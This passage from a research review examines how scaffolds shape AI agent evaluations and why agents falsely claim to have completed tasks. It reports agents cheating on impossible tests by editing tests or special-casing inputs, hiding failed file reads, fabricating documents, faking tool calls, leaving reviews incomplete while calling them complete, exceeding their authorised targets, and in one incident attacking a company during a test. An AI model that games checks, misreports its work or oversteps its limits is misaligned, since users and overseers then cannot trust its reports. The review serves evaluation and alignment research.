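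The Institute tested the models in only one scaffold, so it could show that they behaved differently there, but not how any of them would behave in another. B1, B2 and B3 used a tool in fewer than 75 per cent of their messages, so the scaffold's automatic reminders to carry on piled up in their context and may have made them perform worse. If so, the model and the scaffold together caused some of the resignations. The Institute acknowledges that it can't tell from its data which problems different prompts or a different agent design would fix.

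### Success rates across scaffolds

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested each of five models in each of three scaffolds, with predictions registered in advance. The models answered questions from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, with three attempts at each question. The first scaffold was ReAct. In the second, the model acted in turn as a planner, an actor that used the tools, and a rater that decided whether the answer was good enough. In the third, the model wrote a plan without tools and then carried it out from a fresh prompt.

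The table gives the percentage of correct answers on the harder of the two levels tested. It leaves out runs affected by a software error in the connection to Anthropic's models.

| Model | ReAct | Planner, actor and rater | Plan, then execute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31 | 51 | 24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52 | 74 | 71 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 56 | 84 | 82 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69 | 75 | 86 |
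| GPT-5.5 | 76 | 78 | 82 |

The effect of the scaffold depended on the model. The plan-then-execute scaffold was the worst of the three for Haiku and the best for Gemini. On these questions, Opus gained 28 points from a better scaffold, more than any other model, although Starace had predicted that scaffolds would matter less for more capable models.

Unlike the others, the ReAct agents had a web browser instead of a search tool and had no text editor, so comparisons with ReAct mix the effect of the loop with the effect of the tools. The other two scaffolds had identical tools, and the effect of switching between them still depended on the model. Haiku scored 26 points lower with plan-then-execute than with the three-role scaffold, while Gemini scored 11 points higher.

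Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, found a similar reversal in a larger collection of 21,730 runs across nine models and nine benchmarks. On Online Mind2Web, a test of web navigation, Claude models did better with the BrowserUse scaffold and OpenAI's models did better with SeeAct. An evaluator who used only one of these scaffolds would have ranked the two companies' models differently depending on which one they chose.

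More tasks would not have settled the ranking, as Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, demonstrate with a later version of the leaderboard's data. They express how well an evaluation ranks models as a reliability between 0 and 1. Even with unlimited tasks, an evaluation that uses n scaffolds cannot exceed

R = V_M / (V_M + V_MS / n),

where V_M is the variance between models that persists across scaffolds and V_MS is the variance from interactions between models and scaffolds. If the two variances are equal, a single scaffold limits reliability to 0.5, and four scaffolds raise the limit to 0.8.

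Across the nine benchmarks, estimated reliability was 0.94 to 0.99 for ranking fixed combinations of model and scaffold, but 0.15 to 0.84 for ranking the models themselves. On Online Mind2Web, unlimited tasks would raise the reliability for models only from 0.148 to 0.153. These estimates are uncertain because each benchmark had only two or three scaffolds, and they concern success rates rather than persistence failures. If persistence failures also depend on the pairing of model and scaffold, an evaluator who sees a model give up in one scaffold learns little about the model by adding more tasks in that scaffold.

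### Comparisons that found little difference

A comparison by METR (2026) supports the opposite conclusion. METR usually measures time horizons in its own general-purpose scaffolds, and critics had suggested that commercial coding agents would do better. METR therefore ran Claude Opus 4.5 in both ReAct and Anthropic's Claude Code, and GPT-5 in both OpenAI's Codex and METR's Triframe. In Triframe, copies of the model propose several actions and rate them, and the scaffold executes the highest-rated one.

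METR recalculated the horizons on many random resamples of the results. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7 per cent of the resamples, so there was little sign that either was better. Codex beat Triframe in 14.5 per cent, so Triframe may have been somewhat better, but the difference was not statistically significant. To check whether Opus had run short of tokens in Claude Code, METR raised the token budget from 8 million to 32 million, and the preliminary result barely changed.

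Neither model ran in the other company's coding agent, so the design was not crossed. In preliminary measurements reported in a footnote, Opus 4.5 did better in ReAct and GPT-5 did better in Triframe, so the effect of METR's own scaffolds may depend on the model.

*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) also found that changing the scaffold didn't help. Four models worked through 58 chains of programming requests in a minimal scaffold and in three others, including Codex. None of the three raised any model's success rate. In 264 cases, a model failed a chain in both the minimal scaffold and one of the others. In 139 of those, it failed first at the same request in both. Some of those requests may have been too hard for that model in any scaffold. The scaffolds started afresh for each request, which would have prevented some of the decline that long runs cause.

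These results are compatible with Starace's large gaps, because a scaffold can add most when it supplies something that the model and the environment don't already provide. Starace switched off the models' extended reasoning, which may have left more for a separate planner or rater to contribute. METR and *BOBA* compared established scaffolds, largely on software work, where an agent can run its code and see the result whichever scaffold it uses.

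### How runs fail in different scaffolds

Two scaffolds with the same success rate can produce different persistence failures. METR saw signs of this, though it did not count the failures by scaffold. In one run in Claude Code, Opus 4.5 made a four-step plan, found only at the last step that its solution was poor, and submitted it instead of trying another approach. METR suggested the model might be reluctant to untick items on a list. GPT-5 in Codex often ended runs by reporting to a nonexistent user and offering to do more. METR thought a prompt against giving up early might improve these agents moderately.

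The clearest evidence comes from *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026), which sorted failures by type in three scaffolds and found that each scaffold had its own pattern of failures, whichever model was running. Agents in Goose tended to stop and say they were stuck. Agents in OpenHands-SDK kept going until they accepted a plausible but wrong solution or ran out of turns. Agents in OpenCode submitted only solutions that passed their tests, but more often ran out of time.

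These patterns correspond roughly to giving up, false completion claims and, in some of the runs that timed out, looping. So the scaffold may largely determine which persistence failure an evaluator sees, though the model or the task may explain why each agent got stuck before it failed. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) similarly reports that changing the scaffold often changed the type of failure instead of reducing all types.

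In the study of terminal tasks described earlier, Zhao and colleagues ran seven models in three scaffolds. Success rates ranged from 19 to 45 per cent across the 21 combinations, but the main cause of failure in every one was what they call epistemic errors, which involve misusing information. This supports Rahman and colleagues' claim that the problem extends beyond any one scaffold, and it comes from a study better designed to test that claim. A scaffold built to prevent such errors might still succeed.

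A failure can also take a different form when the model changes but the scaffold doesn't. *Harness Leverage Across Model Size* (2026) tested small models (0.75 to 4.7 billion parameters) in five scaffolds. One scaffold required a command in every reply and ended the run if the model repeatedly failed to include one. With a 3.7-billion-parameter model, runs no longer ended this way, but the agent ran out of time in five of eighteen cases. Scaffolds also sometimes reported a run as complete when the agent had written nothing. An evaluator who relied on that report would have recorded a false completion claim that the model never made.

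The closest thing to a measure of persistence in a crossed design is Starace's recovery rate, the share of runs with at least one tool error that still ended in a correct answer. On the harder questions it averaged 38 per cent in ReAct, 57 per cent in the three-role scaffold and 51 per cent in plan-then-execute. Part of the difference arises because ReAct agents answered fewer questions correctly overall. However, accuracy in runs with an error was about 19 percentage points below overall accuracy in ReAct, compared with 8 to 12 points below in the other two, so errors seem to have done more damage in ReAct. Starace did not count how often agents looped or gave up.

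Kapoor and colleagues used a language model to examine 1,634 transcripts from 36 combinations of model and scaffold. Runs in which the agent corrected a mistake were 1.5 to 4 times as likely to succeed, but both the correction and the task may have been easier for the agent in those runs. The researchers also found that some models, including Claude Opus 4.1, withheld answers on AssistantBench, a set of web tasks, even after finding the information they needed. This could look like giving up, but it was a response to the benchmark's instruction not to guess. The instruction hurt only some models, so neither it nor the model alone explains the failure.

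### When more scaffolding doesn't help

*Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) reviewed 27 papers covering 19 benchmarks and found that additional scaffolding did not consistently improve agents' reliability. This suggests that scaffolding is not a general cure. Results would be mixed in this way if a scaffold's effect depended on the model, since a scaffold that helps one model may do nothing for another or even hinder it.

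*It's Not the Capability* (2026) reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash broke the required answer format once in a light scaffold and ten times in one with more instructions about process. It apparently understood the tasks but kept adding explanations that the format did not allow. An engineer who added those instructions to prevent careless mistakes would have caused more format errors.

Weaker models may fail to use the help at all. Lin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit*, started six models in the same scaffold and let a language model improve it between batches of tasks. The improvements were mainly "skills", written procedures that the agent could load when a task needed them. The researchers measured success on SWE-bench Verified and used another benchmark, SkillsBench, to measure how often agents loaded and followed the skills.

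| Model | SWE-bench success before | Gain in points | Runs that loaded a skill | Followed the skill once loaded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 3.6% | 4.4 | 25% | 14% |
| Qwen3-235B | 20.7% | 19.3 | 96% | 35% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 26.2% | 15.8 | 45% | 44% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 66.0% | 2.4 | 79% | 60% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.2% | 2.8 | 96% | 73% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 74.2% | 2.6 | 96% | 76% |

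Models of middling capability gained most on SWE-bench. Lin and colleagues attribute the strongest models' small gains to a lack of room for improvement, and the weakest models' small gains to failures to load or follow the skills. But the pattern is not that regular. Qwen3-32B gained only 4.4 points, yet this more than doubled its success rate. On SkillsBench, Haiku gained most, at 15.1 points, and Qwen3-32B gained as much as Opus. Each gain is also the best of three results, one for each model that wrote improvements, which makes all the gains look somewhat larger.

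How adherence changed during a run is more relevant to long-horizon coherence. A language model scored how closely each agent was following its skill, from 0 to 1. Qwen3-32B's average fell from 0.52 just after loading the skill to 0.13 at the end, while Opus 4.6's fell only from 0.89 to 0.80. In one run, the first method in the procedure Qwen3-32B had loaded failed, and the agent ended the run without trying the alternatives the procedure listed for that case.

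This weakens the case that such failures can be fixed in the scaffold. The remedy was already in the agent's context, but following it to the end required the coherence that the agent lacked. A scaffold that enforced the alternatives in code might have worked where written advice did not, but then the scaffold, not the agent, would have decided to continue. Writing the advice was easier than following it. The average gain differed by at most 3.1 points on any benchmark depending on which model wrote the improvements, and a model with 9 billion parameters did about as well as Opus.

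Lin and colleagues changed the advice available to the agents but not the rules for ending a run, and did not report rates of looping or giving up. Answering the question requires the rate of each persistence failure for every combination of model and scaffold. None of these comparisons reported that, with the partial exception of *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*.

### When a failure disappears in a later model

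The disappearance of a failure in newer models doesn't alone show whether it was a shallow habit or a real limit, because training can remove either. B2 and B3 wrote resignation messages, and the newer B5 rarely did. If training removes such a failure within a year or so, it may have been only a habit. But training can also overcome a real limit, as it did when Qwen3's thinking models stopped copying their own mistakes.

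If a developer briefly retrains a model and it stops quitting early, while its reasoning and programming scores stay the same, habit is a better explanation for the quitting than a lack of ability. New releases rarely allow this comparison because developers change many things at once. In the UK AI Security Institute's review, the newest models solved 55 per cent of the tasks at least once, two to four times as many as models from early 2024.

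The Institute's checks for resignation included failed runs, and even in those the newer models, A4 and B5, kept working and almost never declared the task impossible or asked for help. This suggests that the tendency to resign is at least partly separate from the ability to solve the task, as people who discount resignation failures argue.

METR's time horizons indicate how fast the models are changing. By its figures of January 2026, the length of task that a model completes half the time rose from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, to 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. That is about a sixtyfold increase, or nearer fiftyfold if GPT-5's figure falls by the full 20 per cent that a later correction took off some recent models. By the same January figures, the horizon had doubled about every 89 days since 2024.

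At that pace, a real limit may not last long. If removing a persistence failure would double an agent's horizon, the trend would produce the same gain in about three months. An evaluator who wrongly discounts the failure overstates what the present model can do, though the estimate may be close to right for its successor. The overstatement is still an error when the decision is whether to release the present model.

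Better knowledge, reasoning and persistence all raise the horizon, so the trend doesn't show why it grew. METR has also changed its scaffolds, and originally developed one of them, Triframe, for o1-preview, so the trend describes combinations of model and scaffold. Individual estimates are also imprecise. METR gave a range of 75 to 350 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and in its May 2026 update it could give only a lower bound of 16 hours for the horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. Tasks that long give an agent the most opportunities to lose track of its work or stop too soon. The horizon therefore can't show whether persistence failures have disappeared in the newest models or now occur only on tasks too long for METR to measure.

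## What a false completion claim shows

Time horizons are based on whether runs pass or fail, so they don't measure what an agent reports about its work. A false completion claim ends a run, but it is also a statement about the work, and it can be false for reasons unrelated to whether the agent could have finished the task.

Suppose a user asks an agent to add up a company's sales for the year from twelve monthly files, but the March file is missing. The agent reports a total for "all twelve months". This could have happened in at least three ways.

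The program that merges the files might fill an empty month with the previous month's figures. The agent sees a table with twelve rows and nothing obviously wrong, and it would miss the error even if it looked again. This is an unseen defect, and failing to find it shows a limit of ability.

The program might instead skip missing files without a warning. The agent can list a folder and count eleven files, but it submits the total without doing so. The false claim then comes from a habit of skipping checks.

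Or the program might stop with an error message saying that the March file does not exist. The agent writes in its reasoning that it will use the average of February and April, but doesn't mention the estimate in its report. This is a misreport, because the agent had evidence that the work was unfinished and reported success anyway. The report is dishonest in the limited sense that it contradicts the agent's own record, which leaves open whether a language model can intend to deceive.

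### Why "artifact or incapacity" misses misreports

The two views of persistence failures disagree about whether the agent could do the work, and a false completion claim doesn't settle that. If nobody has the March figures, no agent can produce the total, so the missing total is not evidence of a weak model. The agent's error was in its report, and it had the information to write an accurate one. But the failure isn't a removable artifact either, because an honest agent would also have had to leave the task unfinished. An evaluator who labelled the run "spurious" and counted it as a success would be crediting the agent with a result it could not have produced.

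The three explanations lead to different predictions about what happens when someone intervenes.

| Intervention | Unseen defect | Skipped check | Misreport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the agent to verify its work | It confirms the total | It lists the folder and finds the gap | It discloses the estimate or repeats the claim |
| Give it a working test | It learns that something is wrong but may not find the cause | It finds the gap and corrects the report | It corrects the report or looks for a way to pass the test anyway |
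| Show the record to the same model in a fresh context | It finds nothing wrong | It notices that the agent never checked the folder | It points out the error message and the estimate |
| Reward admissions of failure in training | Little change | More checking, if only accurate admissions earn the reward | Fewer false claims, but no more finished tasks |

Real cases can be harder to classify. If the error message appeared 300 steps earlier and the scaffold has since cut it from the record, the agent can no longer see it, so an apparent misreport is closer to an unseen defect. Evaluators often rely on a model's written reasoning to tell the cases apart, but that evidence is getting weaker. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning.

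### Missing files and broken tools

Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, built 200 tasks much like the sales example. In some, they disabled the tools for reading the file the user had supplied. In others, the user asked for a document that did not exist online, then set a further task based on it. The researchers tested eleven models, all from 2025 or earlier, and used GPT-5 to judge whether each final answer disclosed the problem.

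| Model | Reading tool broken, failure not reported | Document does not exist, failure not reported | Document does not exist, agent fabricated it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 27.5% | 42.5% | 25.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50.0% | 52.5% | 45.0% |
| GPT-5 | 62.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 70.0% | 60.0% | 52.5% |
| Kimi K2 | 97.5% | 62.5% | 55.0% |
| Average of all eleven | 62.5% | 60.7% | 45.0% |

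The last column excludes fabricated files with any hint that they were synthetic. GPT-5 often fabricated files too, but labelled them as synthetic.

In some of these runs, the agent clearly misreported its results. In one, the log contained the line "Dose found: None", and the agent then gave a specific dose of a medicine with a plausible explanation. Guo and colleagues selected ten such runs to illustrate the behaviour, so the runs show that it happens but not how often.

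The prompt partly explains why the agents did not report failures. Many of the reading tasks required an answer in a fixed format, such as one option from a list, which left little room to say that the file would not open. When the researchers dropped this requirement, the share of unreported failures fell from 87.5 to 47.5 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus, from 95 to 72.5 per cent for Kimi K2 and from 87.5 to 52.5 per cent for GLM-4.5. In a separate test, telling the same three models not to guess and to report any problem greatly reduced concealment but did not end it. The rate fell from 64 to 25 per cent for DeepSeek, from 83 to 50 per cent for Kimi and from 78 to 30 per cent for GLM.

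### Tests that no correct program can pass

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) made honest success impossible by taking programming tasks from two existing benchmarks and changing the tests to contradict the written specification. In one task, a function that should have returned 2 for a certain input could pass only if it returned 3. In a second version of each task, the tests required two incompatible answers. The researchers told agents to follow the specification and to stop and explain if a test was wrong, so any pass counted as cheating.

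On tasks based on real software bugs, GPT-5 cheated in 76 per cent of cases with one altered test and 54 per cent of those with contradictory tests. Claude Opus 4.1 cheated in 50 per cent of the contradictory cases and o3 in 49 per cent. Cheating was much rarer on short, single-function problems, where GPT-5's rate with one altered test was 2.9 per cent. Some agents edited the tests, although the instructions forbade it. Others wrote code that returned the required answer only for the test's input.

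Code of that second kind is unlikely to come from a defect the agent didn't notice. To write code that returns 3 for one particular input and correct answers for all others, the agent has to treat the test and the specification differently. Other cases are less clear. Claude Opus 4.1 justified one wrong solution as backward compatibility, and Zhong and colleagues could not tell whether the model had made up an excuse or misunderstood the task.

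Stricter prompts greatly reduced cheating on the short problems. With contradictory tests, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 92 per cent under a looser prompt to 1 per cent under the strictest, while o3's fell from more than 85 to 33 per cent. On the real software bugs, a stricter prompt lowered GPT-5's rate only from 66 to 54 per cent.

Giving agents a way to stop without claiming success helped more there. They could end the run by submitting a phrase that asked for human intervention. GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54 to 9 per cent and o3's from 49 to 12 per cent, though the option had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. Performance on the original, solvable tasks dropped only slightly. The OpenAI models could therefore usually tell a broken task from a solvable one, and much of their cheating depended on having no accepted way to report that a task was broken.

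Anthropic runs a similar test on its own models, measuring how often they cheat on impossible coding problems. *Claude Code*, a web page that summarises parts of the company's system cards (the safety reports that developers publish with new models), gives the results. Claude Mythos Preview cheated 37.5 per cent of the time, Claude Opus 4.6 45 per cent and Claude Sonnet 4.6 40 per cent. When the prompt warned against cheating, the rates were 20, 37.5 and 27.5 per cent respectively.

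A cheat becomes a false claim only if the agent presents it as a proper solution. *Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) found that Claude 5.5 models disclosed every cheat on impossible tasks when asked for a final report, but almost none when not asked. When a cheat goes undisclosed, the user gets a misleading impression that asking for a report would have corrected.

### False reports about work that agents could have done

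*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents also misreport work they could have done, which impossible tasks cannot show. It used five review tasks, including a security audit of a billing service and a check of a collection of mathematical proofs. Each agent was asked in its prompt to report how it had scoped its review. All the files fitted within every model's context window, and most models ran in their developers' own coding agents.

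The researchers then checked the transcripts to see which files the agent had opened, counting a file if even one distinctive line from it appeared. Even by this lenient standard, agents missed at least one file entirely in 67.9 per cent of runs. A language model compared each final report with the list of files and sorted the incomplete reviews into three groups. The table gives the counts for six of the twelve models, each with 100 runs.

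| Model | Incomplete reviews | Claimed to be complete | Did not mention the gap | Disclosed the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 53 | 39 | 1 | 13 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59 | 34 | 22 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 61 | 36 | 0 | 25 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 67 | 42 | 15 | 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75 | 48 | 14 | 13 |
| Grok 4.6 | 82 | 8 | 54 | 20 |

Across all twelve models, 52.8 per cent of incomplete reviews came with a false claim of completeness, and another 27.5 per cent did not disclose the gap. More capable models were no more likely to disclose it.

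The agents left files unread mostly out of habit, since opening a file takes one command and each of these six models opened every file in some runs. Their false claims of a complete review are harder to classify. An agent's context included a record of the files it had opened, so the claim contradicted evidence it had. The agent might have lost count, but that probably isn't the whole explanation, because agents that had read less than a tenth of the material claimed a complete review about as often as those that had read nearly all of it. If losing count were the only cause, false claims should be most common when only a file or two was missing.

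The rates would probably be lower in ordinary use, because Smyth and colleagues chose large, scattered collections of files after finding that simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour. They also refined the tasks mainly by testing Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against that model.

The best figures for real use come from Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*. They examined 435 reports from recorded sessions between developers and coding agents, and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 (37 per cent). That figure includes claims that went further than the evidence as well as claims the evidence contradicted, so it is not a rate of misreports.

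One of Yang and colleagues' cases looks like a skipped check. An agent changed a program to create its database tables on startup and reported that the tables would now exist. The user restarted the program and got the same errors. The agent re-examined its code only then, and found that the code discarded every database command because each one began with a comment. The agent could find the fault when challenged, as the table of predictions suggests. But Yang and colleagues built this part of their collection from cases in which the agent had admitted the error, so it can't show how often a challenge works.

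Other studies also found agents vouching for work they had not checked. In *AgentSWE* (2026), where coding agents built and improved other agents, the records contradicted nine of the final reports that claimed completion and none of the 21 that admitted partial completion or failure. In four of the nine, the agent claimed that code worked or that it had verified the code, though the final version had never been run. *Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026), a commentary on Anthropic's review of 886 internal sessions with Claude Mythos 5, describes the model skipping checks that would have taken almost no effort and presenting guesses as facts.

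False claims are rarer when someone else can check. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, studied 1,730 failed runs by customer service agents. The agents claimed success in 45 per cent of the failed airline runs and 47 per cent of the failed retail runs, but in only 3 per cent of the failed telephone-support runs, where the simulated customer could also check the state of the system. The telephone tasks differed in other ways too, so Advani does not claim that the checking caused the difference.

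The evidence on fresh contexts is mixed. Advani gave finished transcripts to five language models and asked whether the agent had completed the task. None separated false from true successes well, even with the full task specification. The best AUROC, the probability of ranking a random false success as more suspicious than a random true one, was 0.65, where 0.5 is chance. The transcripts may not have shown many of the defects, though the judges may also have been weak.

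Yang and colleagues got much better results by giving GPT-6 Astra a report, the record of the work behind it and a guide to common kinds of false claim. The model's judgements about which reports were faithful closely matched those of human annotators, with a macro-F1 score of 93 per cent, about 13 points higher than when it was simply asked to find false claims. The judge was newer and the question was easier, since comparing a report with a record doesn't require knowing whether the work was correct. Still, the result suggests that a current model can spot many false claims in a transcript when it has no other task.

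### What the developers' own tests count

Developers now measure some of this behaviour themselves. As Smyth and colleagues note, Anthropic's system cards for its Claude 5 models include scores for "false completion claims", and OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours found in coding work. Most published figures measure something narrower or broader than a false claim at the end of a task.

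One of Anthropic's tests comes close to measuring false completion claims. A model has to summarise a coding transcript, prepared in advance, that contains failures a user would probably miss. The firm Digital Applied (2026), citing Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, reports that Fable 5's summaries were dishonest 4.6 per cent of the time, compared with 65.2 per cent for the older Sonnet 4.6. Another Anthropic test uses faulty data and code that mishandles it, and counts how often the model notices the problem but reports the numbers anyway. Claude Opus 4.8 never did so in this test.

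Fable 5's low rate seems to conflict with Smyth and colleagues' results, in which it claimed that 39 of 53 incomplete reviews were complete, but the tasks differ in an important way. Summarising a prepared transcript is like being questioned in a fresh context, because the model did not do the work and has nothing else to finish. In the reviewing jobs, it had to report on its own long run while also writing up its findings. The contrast suggests that Fable 5 can report failures accurately when it is shown them but often fails to do so at the end of its own work.

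Anthropic also reports that Mythos 5.1 is less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. The test for this counts how often a model follows instructions to state something it has elsewhere identified as false, so it measures obedience as much as truthfulness about the model's own work.

OpenAI's headline figures measure what agents do more than what they report. In a simulation of over 54,000 internal coding tasks, OpenAI flagged GPT-6 Astra for higher-severity misaligned behaviour about half as often as GPT-5.6 Sol, but that category includes more than false claims. In a second test, OpenAI gave agents difficult or impossible tasks and counted how often they went beyond the target they were authorised to work on. Sol did so 48 per cent of the time without its production safeguards, and Astra never did. An agent could stay within its authorised target and still report a success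 it had not achieved.

### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

In an ordinary capability test, the evaluator has to decide how to score a success achieved by cheating. In June 2026, METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model it had tested in its ReAct scaffold. METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. In some runs, Sol hid code in intermediate submissions to reveal what the hidden tests contained.

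| Treatment of cheating runs | 50 per cent time horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Suppose a model makes ten attempts at a task, of which three succeed honestly, three fail honestly and four are cheats. Its success rate is 30 per cent if the cheats count as failures, 50 per cent if the evaluator discards them and 70 per cent if they count as successes. How the evaluator scores cheats can therefore put a task above or below the 50 per cent success rate that defines the time horizon.

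What the evaluator wants to know is how often the model would have succeeded in those four runs if it had not cheated. Call that probability q. The honest success rate is then

(3 + 4q) / 10.

Counting cheats as failures assumes that q is 0, and counting them as successes assumes that it is 1. Even discarding them assumes that q is 0.5, the success rate in the six honest runs, which is too generous if the model cheats mainly when it is stuck. Smyth and colleagues cite a finding by METR that fits this pattern: cheating was more common on its hardest tasks. Zhong and colleagues found the opposite in their impossible tasks, where agents cheated more on problems whose original versions were easier. So q could be low for some tasks and high for others.

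Discarding also left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks, which helps explain the very wide interval. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that the lowest estimate would put Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. METR considered none of the three estimates robust, so it relied on other benchmark scores and the general trend to conclude that Sol was not far ahead of existing models. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

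METR says the wording of prompts and instructions can affect how often a model cheats. A run in which the model cheats therefore lacks evidence about the model's ability, but the evaluator may be able to get some of that evidence by fixing the exploit or changing the instructions and running the task again.

### Rewards for looking finished

Agents may misreport their work and skip checks because their training rewards it. In reinforcement learning, an agent often gets a single reward at the end of a run. If the grader relies on the agent's final report, a convincing claim gets the same reward as finished work and takes less effort. The agent still does the work on easy tasks, so its claims about them are true, but on long or tedious tasks it may claim to have done work that it hasn't.

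Smyth and colleagues describe two versions of this idea, though their experiment tests neither. In the first, graders mistake false claims for successes during training. In the second, the training tasks are so easy that false claims never arise, so nothing in training distinguishes finishing a task from claiming to have finished it.

There is good evidence that language models used as graders can make the first mistake. Advani found that they rated runs containing confident phrases about success 0.27 to 0.36 points more complete, regardless of the outcome. Yang and colleagues describe a case from another project where a model trained to predict the results of tool calls began adding assurances of success to its predictions. A judge gave it higher scores, but its accuracy did not improve. According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI attributed o3's false claims about its own actions to graders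 that had rewarded attempts that looked successful.

If bad grading causes the problem, better grading should remove it, and false claims would be another artifact of training. A simple calculation shows how good the grading has to be. Suppose that a report of success earns a reward of 1 unless the grader catches a false one, in which case it earns 0. The grader catches a fraction d of false reports, and an honest admission of failure earns a. An agent that has failed does better on average by claiming success whenever

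1 − d > a.

If an agent gets no reward for admitting failure, falsely claiming success raises its expected reward unless the grader catches every false claim. If admitting failure earns 0.3 of the reward for success, the grader has to catch at least 70 per cent of false claims to remove that advantage. Zhong and colleagues' language model monitors caught 86 to 89 per cent of cheats on short programming problems but only 42 to 65 per cent on real software bugs.

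Raising the reward for admitting failure from 0 to a reduces what an agent gains by turning a failure into a success, from 1 to 1 − a. If effort is also penalized, the agent will stop trying sooner, so a developer who uses too large a reward to train away false claims may make the agent give up more often.

Smyth and colleagues report that OpenAI has tried this remedy, training models on tasks they could not complete and rewarding honest admissions. GPT-5 had also been trained against deception, which Guo and colleagues think is the likely reason that it always reported when a document did not exist. But it failed to report a missing download tool in 72.5 per cent of cases and a broken reading tool in 62.5 per cent, so what it learned about one kind of failure did not carry over to similar ones. The three GPT-5.6 models in Smyth and colleagues' study are newer still. In their incomplete runs,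 they claimed a complete review 48.4 per cent of the time and were misleading 93.6 per cent of the time.

These results don't refute the case for better graders, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how much of the training used them. But they suggest the failure isn't easy to fix, since a developer with strong reasons to remove it has only partly succeeded. A grader that reads the full transcript should do better than one that reads only the report, although agents can falsify transcripts too. Smyth and colleagues cite METR's analysis of the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face during a test. METR found clear evidence of faked tool calls in at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts.

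### Whether the agent could have finished

A false completion claim is poor evidence that the agent couldn't do the work. In Smyth and colleagues' reviewing jobs, agents reported a planted defect 83 per cent of the time if they had read all the lines needed to identify it, and 2 per cent of the time if they had not. In runs where the agent falsely claimed a complete review, it missed 58 per cent of the defects, compared with 32 per cent in runs where it opened every file. Much of that difference probably comes from files that the agents could have opened but didn't.

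An honest report also does not mean that the agent did better work. In the runs where the agent disclosed gaps in its review, it missed 77 per cent of the defects, more than in the runs where it claimed to have finished. The disclosure still protects the user, who learns that the review is unfinished.

Nor does a false completion claim show that the agent could have finished the task otherwise. When Zhong and colleagues let agents ask for human help, GPT-5 cheated far less but completed none of the impossible tasks. Even on solvable tasks, blocking the claim may not be enough. In Liu's database experiment, most agents whose premature answers were ruled out still did not obtain the missing material.

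A misreport shows that the agent had evidence of the problem, and if the agent worked around the problem, as in the sales example, it also responded to that evidence. The agent was therefore able to detect that particular defect, but it may not have been able to repair it. An evaluator could test this by putting the March figures in an archive elsewhere on the machine, rejecting the false total and letting the agent continue. If the agent finds the archive and corrects the total, it was able to finish the task it had misreported. If it only invents a better estimate, it has failed at the work as well as the report.

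## How the threat model decides which failures count

In ordinary use, no evaluator rejects the false total and sends the agent back to work. An accountant might notice that March is missing and ask the agent to look again, but if nobody checks the report, the false total stays in it.

People who count persistence failures usually have in mind the agent as deployed, with its normal prompts, tools and supervision, while people who discount them have in mind the best agent someone could build from the model. This difference explains part of their disagreement. The threat model determines which of these systems an evaluator should assess. Under METR's example protocol, developers adjust a measured score for each decision they face, such as storing a model's weights (the trained parameters, which let anyone who has them run and modify a copy), using the model internally or releasing it. A developer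 who plans to publish the weights has to allow for other people training the model further.

### Who could repair the failure

| Who runs the agent | Who could repair a persistence failure | Main cost of the repair |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary user with a commercial agent | The user, by noticing the problem and asking again; the company, by changing the product | The user's attention |
| Skilled group that can restart and correct the agent | Members of the group, during or between runs | Skilled labour and extra runs |
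| Someone who holds the weights | The holder, by training the model further | Computing hardware, training examples and expertise |
| Agent with no human helper | The agent itself, or software that someone installed beforehand | Preparation before the start; afterwards, possibly the whole task |

An ordinary user can read the result and object to it, but usually can't change the scaffold or the training. The company can, though it may have good reasons not to. METR lists one cause of spurious failures as the difference between behaviour that suits a product and behaviour that scores well in a test. An agent that stops to ask for approval is convenient for a programmer at a desk, but it fails a test in which nobody answers. An evaluator concerned with ordinary users should therefore test the product as sold and count most of its failures, with some allowance for users who find and share better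 prompts.

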